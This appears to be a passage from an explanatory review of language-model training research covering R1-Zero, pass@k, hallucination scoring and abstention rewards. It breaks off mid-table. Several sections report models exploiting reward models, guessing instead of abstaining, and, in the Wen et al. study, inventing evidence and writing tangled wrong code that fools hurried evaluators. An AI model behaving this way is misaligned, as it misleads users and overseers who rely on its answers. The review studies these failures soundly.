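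Training on weak labels can also improve a model's internal representations beyond what its answers show. On a set of the language tasks, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could tell right answers from wrong ones 72% of the time before the model was trained on weak labels, and 78% afterward. That is close to the 82% reached by training the whole model on correct answers. But the classifier needed correct answers to learn from, so this doesn't yet give people a way to extract knowledge they can't check.

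Another approach is to train only on correct answers to easy questions, which some optimists about the SmartVault expected to work. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the full range of questions. On chess, training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher the models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports much of this mathematically. It derives upper and lower limits on the student's error, which depend mainly on the teacher's quality and what the training objective rewards, and it warns against training for too long on weak labels. It also proves that for some tasks, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that disagrees with a weak teacher isn't necessarily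 failing to learn.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Checking answers for correctness removes the need for a weak teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large-scale test of this with R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek's R1 model. The developers trained the pretrained model with reward, without imitation training first. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic with checkable answers, but no worked solutions. The score depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places. The developers did not use a reward model for these problems because they had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

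For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's score r with the others in its group:

advantage of an answer = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (leaving aside the marks for format). If all 16 are wrong, they get the same mark for correctness, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only about 15% of groups will contain a right answer. The starting model's ability therefore limits what it can learn from reward, much as it did for the password-locked models.

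On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using its most common answer over repeated attempts raised this to 86.7%. Accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give a single-attempt score of 71.0%; the 77.9% figure comes from a later revision of DeepSeek's paper. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek argues that human solutions can hold a model back because they usually leave out this kind of checking.

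R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the developers trained R1 by alternating between imitation and reward. They tested the model after each stage. The tests included SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and AlpacaEval, where a judge chooses between two models' answers.

| Version | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
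| R1-Zero | reward for correctness | 77.9% | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| R1, first stage | imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 17.8% | 50.1% |
| R1, second stage | reward, mainly for correctness | 74.0% | 28.2% | 55.8% |
| R1, third stage | imitation of a larger, selected set | 78.1% | 24.9% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | reward for correctness and approval | 79.8% | 30.1% | 87.6% |

The last stage, which included approval training, raised the score on AlpacaEval, which measures a judge's preferences, by 25 points, but raised the score on AIME, a test of math problem solving, by less than 2. The developers used approval rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

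Mathematics and programming problems are unlikely to teach a model many new facts, yet reward raised the SimpleQA score from 17.8% to 28.2% in the second stage, and the next round of imitation lowered it again. The most likely explanation is that reward made the model better at using facts it already had from pretraining. However, DeepSeek ran these stages only once and on different data, so the scores are only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

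R1-Zero's score shows how well a model can do when it is trained with a check of correctness and no human solutions. It doesn't show that human solutions would have done worse, which would require a matched run on the same problems. The first stage of R1 can't serve as that run because DeepSeek designed the process so that R1 would inherit R1-Zero's reasoning. R1-Zero also started from a pretrained model whose data included a lot of mathematics and code, and the developers found that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

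### Does the ability carry over?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares the two methods more directly, using tasks whose rules or appearance the researchers could change after training. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is imitation training, and RL is reinforcement learning, here rewarding the outcome.) In one task, a model navigates using street-level images. Models trained with RL coped better with changed rules and unfamiliar images, while those trained by imitation tended to apply the old rules. RL also made the models better at recognising what was in the images. But RL worked only after some imitation training, because without it the models didn't produce answers in a stable format.

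Part of the difference may come from the examples the model imitates. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which also studies models that take images, tries to close the gap by filtering the imitation data. It cites evidence that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model's answers than after their own reward training. The earlier paper's title is therefore too sweeping as a rule about the two methods, since what imitation can do depends heavily on the examples.

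### New ability, or the same ability more often?

A model that goes from solving 16% of problems to 78% has plainly become more useful. It is harder to tell whether it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, because the original model might also have solved them with enough attempts.

Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the check. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of passing is:

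pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After reward training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the original scores 2%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original scores 92%, while the trained model cannot exceed 50%. The original starts to score higher at 35 attempts.

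Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after training on verified outcomes in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

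Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. Six different reward algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's output more varied restored only part of the lost range.

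The narrowing isn't what ideal reward training would do. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula from the first section turns a success rate of p into:

p′ = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is never lower than p, so ideal training can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, whatever the value of β. The loss must come from how real training falls short of the ideal. One plausible cause is that the model learns little from problems it rarely solves, while updates from easier problems change how it approaches the hard ones. Having the model write 32 answers to each problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model made pass@128 much lower, though such a penalty might be expected to preserve the model's range.

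Imitation did better on this measure. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 scored well above the original model at every number of attempts. This suggests that imitating a strong teacher can add ability, while reward mainly makes existing ability more reliable. The result reverses the simple view that reward can take a model beyond its teacher's ability and imitation cannot, but only when the student has a better teacher to copy. R1 itself learned much of its reasoning through reward.

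### Right answers for wrong reasons

The main objection to pass@k is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the correct numerical answer by guessing or through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. On five mathematics tests, the paper compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reward training, using another language model to check each solution several times. It reports that the original model frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, and argues that rewarding only the answer still encourages correct reasoning. Its theory covers the problems used in training and doesn't guarantee that the improvement extends to others.

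Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read some of the solutions. They checked the hardest problems each model solved on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems with the original model and 23 out of 25 with the trained model. On AIME problems, the counts were 5 out of 6 for the original model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. They found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics, even though a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of programming tests.

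Both findings can be true, because a model may usually reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still produce one good solution in a few hundred attempts. But the hand-checked samples are very small, and the automatic check used a model with only 8 billion parameters, which could repeat the same mistake each time it checked a solution.

The dispute remains open as of late 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) claims that reward training can take a model beyond its original abilities if developers order the problems well. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) accepts that rewarding only the final answer can also improve the reasoning. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and companies now use far more computation for reward training than was used in the runs that team studied. New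 mathematical results from recent models, described in a later section, don't settle the dispute unless we also know how often the same models would have succeeded before reward training.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability the model already had. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, and needs roughly 26,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding once. If reward training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the proof 37% of the time. The model could already do each step before that training, but it could not complete the whole proof in any practical number of attempts.

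When the goal is to bring out knowledge that people lack, the gain in reliability may matter more than the dispute. The original model's wider range is useful to someone who can check all 128 attempts to find one right answer, but it is of little use when nobody can tell which answer is right.

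## Experiments on questions the model cannot answer

In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, Schulman raised the worry that training a model to imitate human answers teaches it to make up an answer when it doesn't know one, instead of honestly saying "I don't know". He thought rewarding the model for its own answers could teach it to abstain.

### How true demonstrations could teach made-up answers

Goldberg applies the argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as what commonly causes flu. Developers train the model to reproduce a correct answer. If the model already has the fact, this strengthens the link between the question and that fact. If it doesn't, it may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn a general habit of giving plausible answers whether or not it has the facts. Developers can't leave out the questions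 that the model lacks the facts for, because they don't know which facts it has.

Made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so over many questions reward training should favour answers based on what the model knows and, when it doesn't know, abstention. Goldberg sees two difficulties. Reward can't strengthen "I don't know" in a model that never says it, so developers may first have to teach the phrase by imitation. The model may then say it too often.

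Leo Gao had made a broader version of the argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. An imitator asks for information as often as its demonstrator does, not as often as it needs to. If the demonstrator knows more, the imitator guesses and then acts as confidently as a person who had the information. Conversely, a model that is better than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator as often as the demonstrator does, and so look less able than it is. The same training could therefore produce made-up answers on some subjects and latent knowledge on others.

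One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that if training updates all the model's parameters, the model should learn the new fact, as it does in pretraining, which nobody accuses of teaching models to lie. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained base model should still make some errors even if all the text it learned from was true. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

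### Teaching a model facts it lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first identified which facts a model lacked, so that they could test what imitation adds. They collected questions about people, places and works, and put each one to Google's PaLM 2-S base model 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions and correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts in each set.

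The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had answered reliably. One trained on facts that the original sometimes got right fell from 98.4% to 97.5%.

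A straight line described the overall pattern well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer and U the number of unknown ones, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Learning a new fact about where a place is located also made the model worse at kinds of question missing from the training set, such as who founded a company. The reader's objection was partly right, since the model did eventually learn the new facts, but it became less accurate on others as a result.

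Imitation also brought out knowledge in this experiment. Training on facts the model only sometimes got right raised its accuracy on similar facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and training was stopped early, the model trained on the original answers got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The model trained on the replacements got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer about 41. Imitation can therefore teach abstention, contrary to Goldberg's claim that developers must use reward for this. But the researchers needed more than 15 million queries to learn what one model knew, and they would have to label the questions again for another model.

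### Bluffing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues thought the damage to answers on unrelated questions probably came from the habit Schulman described, answering without grounds. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested that explanation against the possibility that new facts overwrite old ones.

They repeated the experiment on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then dropped to 78% as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

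The researchers then taught the models invented facts and found that the names of the invented places mattered a great deal. After learning that a fictional city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of new facts. When the places had random codes for names, a million new facts did almost no damage. The names shouldn't matter if a model is learning to answer without grounds. The researchers conclude that the main cause is interference between facts that the network represents in similar ways. Sun and colleagues (2025), whose work *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews, found that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which fits this account.

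A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, much like the KL penalty in reward training, cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The penalty also helped on Alpaca, a more ordinary set of instructions and answers, where accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4.

These results are a serious problem for Schulman's explanation of the lost accuracy. A model that used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece has lost a fact rather than learned to bluff. But both experiments measured errors on questions the model could once answer, whereas his argument is mainly about questions it never could. Kang and colleagues (2024) studied those questions more directly and found, according to Gekhman and colleagues, that a model facing an unfamiliar question imitates the responses its training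 data gave to unfamiliar questions. On that evidence, demonstrators who always answer confidently do teach the model to do the same. The success of the "I don't know" labels also supports this.

### Copying a stronger model

In 2023 many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers, and Goldberg expected his argument to apply to these models too. An open model and ChatGPT know different facts, so the open model would learn to make up answers where ChatGPT knew more, and perhaps to decline questions it could have answered where ChatGPT knew less.

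In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained such students from open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowdworkers compared a student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

Tests with known answers gave a very different picture. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

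| Model | Natural Questions, 7 billion parameters | Natural Questions, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17% | 20% |
| After imitating ChatGPT's conversations | 10% | 15% |
| After imitating ChatGPT on similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31% | 31% |

The students had copied ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT's answers tend to contain lists. When one did, the original 13-billion-parameter model also produced a list 13% of the time, the student 81% of the time, and ChatGPT, answering the same prompt again, 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one machine learning algorithm improves on another, a student gave an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

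The drop in accuracy after imitating conversations is poor evidence for Schulman's argument, because Gudibande and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the conversational style of the training data and the format of the test. The gain from copying factual answers counts somewhat against the argument, since ChatGPT presumably knew many facts the students didn't. The crowdworkers' ratings are more relevant, because people who lacked the time or expertise to check the students' wrong answers accepted them, even though nobody had rewarded the students for fooling anyone. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Approval training that relied on either kind of evaluator would have rewarded the errors along with the style.

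### Why a right-or-wrong score favours guessing

Reward training penalises made-up answers only if they score worse than abstaining. Under the most common scoring rule they don't, because a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never scores lower, however small p is.

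Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know, but if it guesses, it averages 64 and gives 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing made-up facts. Developers who choose models by these scores are therefore selecting for guessing, even if their training rewards something else.

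The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a wrong answer cost c points, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering is then:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, set c / (1 + c) equal to t and solve for c:

c = t / (1 − t)

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. (The paper's text misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, one that is 60% sure loses 0.6, and one that is 75% sure breaks even. In the 100-question example, the honest model still scores 60, but the guesser now scores 64 − 36 × 3, or −44. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

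Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions of mainstream benchmarks, as some human exams do, and not just in specialised tests for made-up answers. A model could then answer cautiously when told to be 90% sure and more freely when told to guess. Without a stated threshold, no model can do best under every penalty for wrong answers unless it is always right.

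### Reward that removes "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested whether training on right-or-wrong scores discourages abstention. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems that were impossible to solve, for example because a necessary number was missing.

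Every model declined fewer unanswerable problems after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, declined 30% of those in one set before training and 8% afterwards. The models' refusal rates were low even before training, and most were close to zero by the end.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for declining to answer them. The same model's refusal rate on that set rose to 85%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school arithmetic and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition. The smallest model learned almost nothing from the 10% mixture and needed 30%.

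This reward differs from the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose because declining a solvable problem still earns 0, so a model that recognises a problem as solvable should guess however unsure it is of the answer. If u is the probability that a problem is unanswerable, declining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u) × p, where p is the chance of solving the problem if it has a solution. When the model can't tell which problems are unanswerable and 10% of them are, it should decline whenever p is below about 11%. When 50% are, it should always decline. That may be why accuracy on solvable problems drops more when a larger share of the training problems are unanswerable. In one model, it fell from about 55% to 45% when half were.

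Song and colleagues claim that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Part of their evidence is that two of the models later declined 94% and 99% of unanswerable factual questions. But the tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had started replying "I don't know" to nearly every factual question would have got the same result.

### A separate score for abstaining

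A better test has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.5. They compared it with several other methods on the same models. These are the averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answering without access to documents:

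| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for questions the model always got wrong | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Imitation of the model's own reasoning, selected in a similar way | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
| Approval training | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
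| Reward, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training the model to imitate correct answers eliminated abstention and raised errors by 22 points, as expected from Schulman's argument. The right-or-wrong reward also eliminated abstention, as expected from the scoring argument, although some of the extra guesses were right. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point.

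Imitation with "I don't know" labels and the three-way reward led the model to abstain at nearly the same rate, but the rewarded model got 31.0% of questions right and the imitator 19.9%. Reward seems to have taught the model much more accurately when to abstain. The imitator also abstained on many problems that the released model could solve. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the released model got 83.0% right, but after imitation with these labels it replied "I don't know" to 91.3% of the problems. With the three-way reward, it got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. Some of this difference probably comes from the format of the demonstrations, because plain imitation of short factual answers also lowered the model's arithmetic score to 16.3%.

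Like DeepSeek's, the algorithm scores each answer relative to its group. Under the right-or-wrong score, wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only these. When the group also contains a right answer, training makes both errors and abstentions less likely. Training with this score can therefore make "I don't know" less likely but never more likely. Under the three-way score, "I don't know" becomes more likely in groups with no right answer and less likely in groups that have one.

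Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering earns more on average when p − (1 − p) is greater than a, or when p is above (1 + a) / 2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. In a test where the model could consult documents, it abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively, and its errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. The model abstained more as the reward rose, as the formula predicts, but that doesn't show that its confidence was accurate.

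### Rewarding stated confidence

A user might prefer an answer with an honest estimate of its reliability to no answer at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give both. It states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the reward is:

R = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is:

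p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q equals p. A model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.64 on average if it states 80%, 0.60 if it claims certainty and 0.55 if it states 50%. If the model states its confidence honestly, the formula simplifies to p², which increases with p, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer that is easier to predict.

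The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt at a hard question. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest confidence, but a model with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy task in which the model could always give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic reward gave an invalid answer nearly every time, so it had almost perfect calibration and an accuracy of 0. The model trained with the Brier reward had an accuracy of 34.4%, and its confidence was on average within about 2 percentage points of its success rate.

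All these remedies act on the scorer's verdict, which can be wrong. Suppose an evaluator accepts every right answer but also a share f of wrong ones, the false positive rate. An answer with probability p of being right then passes with probability p + (1 − p)f, and this number has to exceed t. With t = 0.75 and its penalty of 3, an evaluator who accepts half of wrong answers lowers the required chance of being right to 50%. If the evaluator accepts three-quarters of them, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The model can also raise f itself by learning to write wrong answers that are harder to fault.

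## Experiments on approval and misleading answers

To find out whether approval training raises evaluators' false positive rate, researchers need people to judge the model's answers from before and after the training, using questions whose correct answers the researchers know. To tell whether approval in particular is the cause, they also need to train another copy of the same model on correctness and see whether it misleads people as much.

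Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for approval training. Their models had first learned by imitation, so the experiment also measures what approval training adds.

### Two tasks and three rewards

One task was reading comprehension, with multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS collection, which average 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

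Both models had about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B imitated 531 examples of answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B imitated 2,148 reference programs. The researchers then trained them further on one of three rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 choices that users of the website Chatbot Arena had made between two chatbots' answers.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model, fitted to 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments like the ones the model would write.
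- For programming, a score of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward uses two easy tests instead of human judgement. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, and they used two tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Strictly speaking, this is verified-outcome training with a weak check, but it imitates a hurried person's judgement quite well. The reward's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between the evaluators and the full set of tests.

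For the final judgements, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read each argument and check it against the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and never judged the same question twice. The researchers had dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model in practice rounds.

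### More approval, more mistakes

Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in all three settings.

| Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

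The reading task offered two answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, even though they could read the passage.

The rises in approval look modest beside the rises in the false positive rate, but a little arithmetic shows where the extra approval went. Let R be the share of all answers that were right and won approval, W the share that were wrong and won approval, and c the share that were right. Then:

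approval = R + W

errors = (c − R) + W

If c stays the same, the change in W is half the sum of the changes in approval and errors, and the change in R is half their difference. For programming, W rises by about 14 points and R hardly moves, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, W rises by 10.8 points and R falls by 4.8, so evaluators also became less likely to accept right answers. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly.

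The false positive rate comes only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, around 100 in each setting. The sample is small, but using the same questions makes the comparison fair. On the reading task, each question had only one wrong answer, so both versions argued for the same answer and only the quality of the argument could differ.

Error rates rose for 71% of individual evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The evaluators were also still trying, since the readers used their full three minutes either way, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

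### How the answers misled people

Before approval training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its wrong answers easier to detect. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to spot. Both versions invented evidence, but the evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

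The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its wrong programs were also more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. These programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. One wrong program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The earlier version's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and its mistake was easy to find.

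Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write bad programs, and a probe detected those programs almost perfectly. The probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that nothing inside the model marked its programs as wrong.

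### The same training with a correctness score

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe repeating the training with the true score in place of the approval score. The reading model earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness went up this time. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than under the other rewards. So further reward training does not in itself make a model much more misleading.

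The programming comparison is the cleaner of the two because both versions rewarded passing tests and differed only in the number of tests. A model that had to pass two easy tests learned to write programs that satisfied a hurried person, while one that had to pass all the tests learned to write better programs. Evaluators' confidence in those better programs also matched their quality more closely. Approval and correctness therefore look like weaker and stronger checks on the same work rather than opposites.

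On the reading task, switching to the correctness reward also removed any reward for the argument, which the approval rewards had covered along with the answer. As a result, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as disapproval, so the false positive rate may be low partly because the arguments were unconvincing. A user of this model would get more right answers but little help in recognising them.

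Wen and colleagues point out that they tested only two tasks, used evaluators of one skill level in each, and asked them only whether answers were right or wrong. The models were small, and people with an hour for each answer would presumably catch more mistakes.

### What the reading model couldn't know

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique in the 2026 blog post track of the machine learning conference ICLR, they report that the training software had cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument they were scoring, not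 the passage, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could easily learn to sound convincing. When the critics reran the training, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then tried to fix the experiment with the general reward. They gave both the model and its reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of after. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. With the new model and prompts but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

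Wen told the critics that the human judges in an earlier experiment didn't have the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other information to make up for it. Wen's team has since added that many training systems shorten their inputs, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The dispute is partly about what counts as normal practice. A reward model that can't consult the evidence resembles a person who has no time to consult it. But the paper presented its method as standard approval training, and a developer who noticed these faults would normally fix them.

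The critique removes most of the reading result's value as evidence of what ordinary approval training does. The result still illustrates well what Lang and colleagues called deceptive inflation, where answers earn reward for looking better than they are. But it isn't evidence that the model hid something it knew, because the model had learned to bluff and had no way of knowing the answer to most questions.

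The critique has gaps too. The critics didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the 28% of answers their repaired model still got wrong were any easier for people to recognize as wrong. They also ran no new training on the programming task, though they found that its software had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result also has a matching control, so it is now the stronger half of the original paper.

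### A shortcut that made summaries more accurate

Evaluators who take shortcuts don't always reward falsehood. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), one of the first attempts to train a language model on human preferences, had the opposite result. The researchers trained a model with 774 million parameters to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each main model, people picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times. The researchers instructed them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

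The model learned to copy whole sentences from the text. The researchers measured how many of the summaries' sentences didn't appear in the source, and checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy.

| Training after pretraining | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
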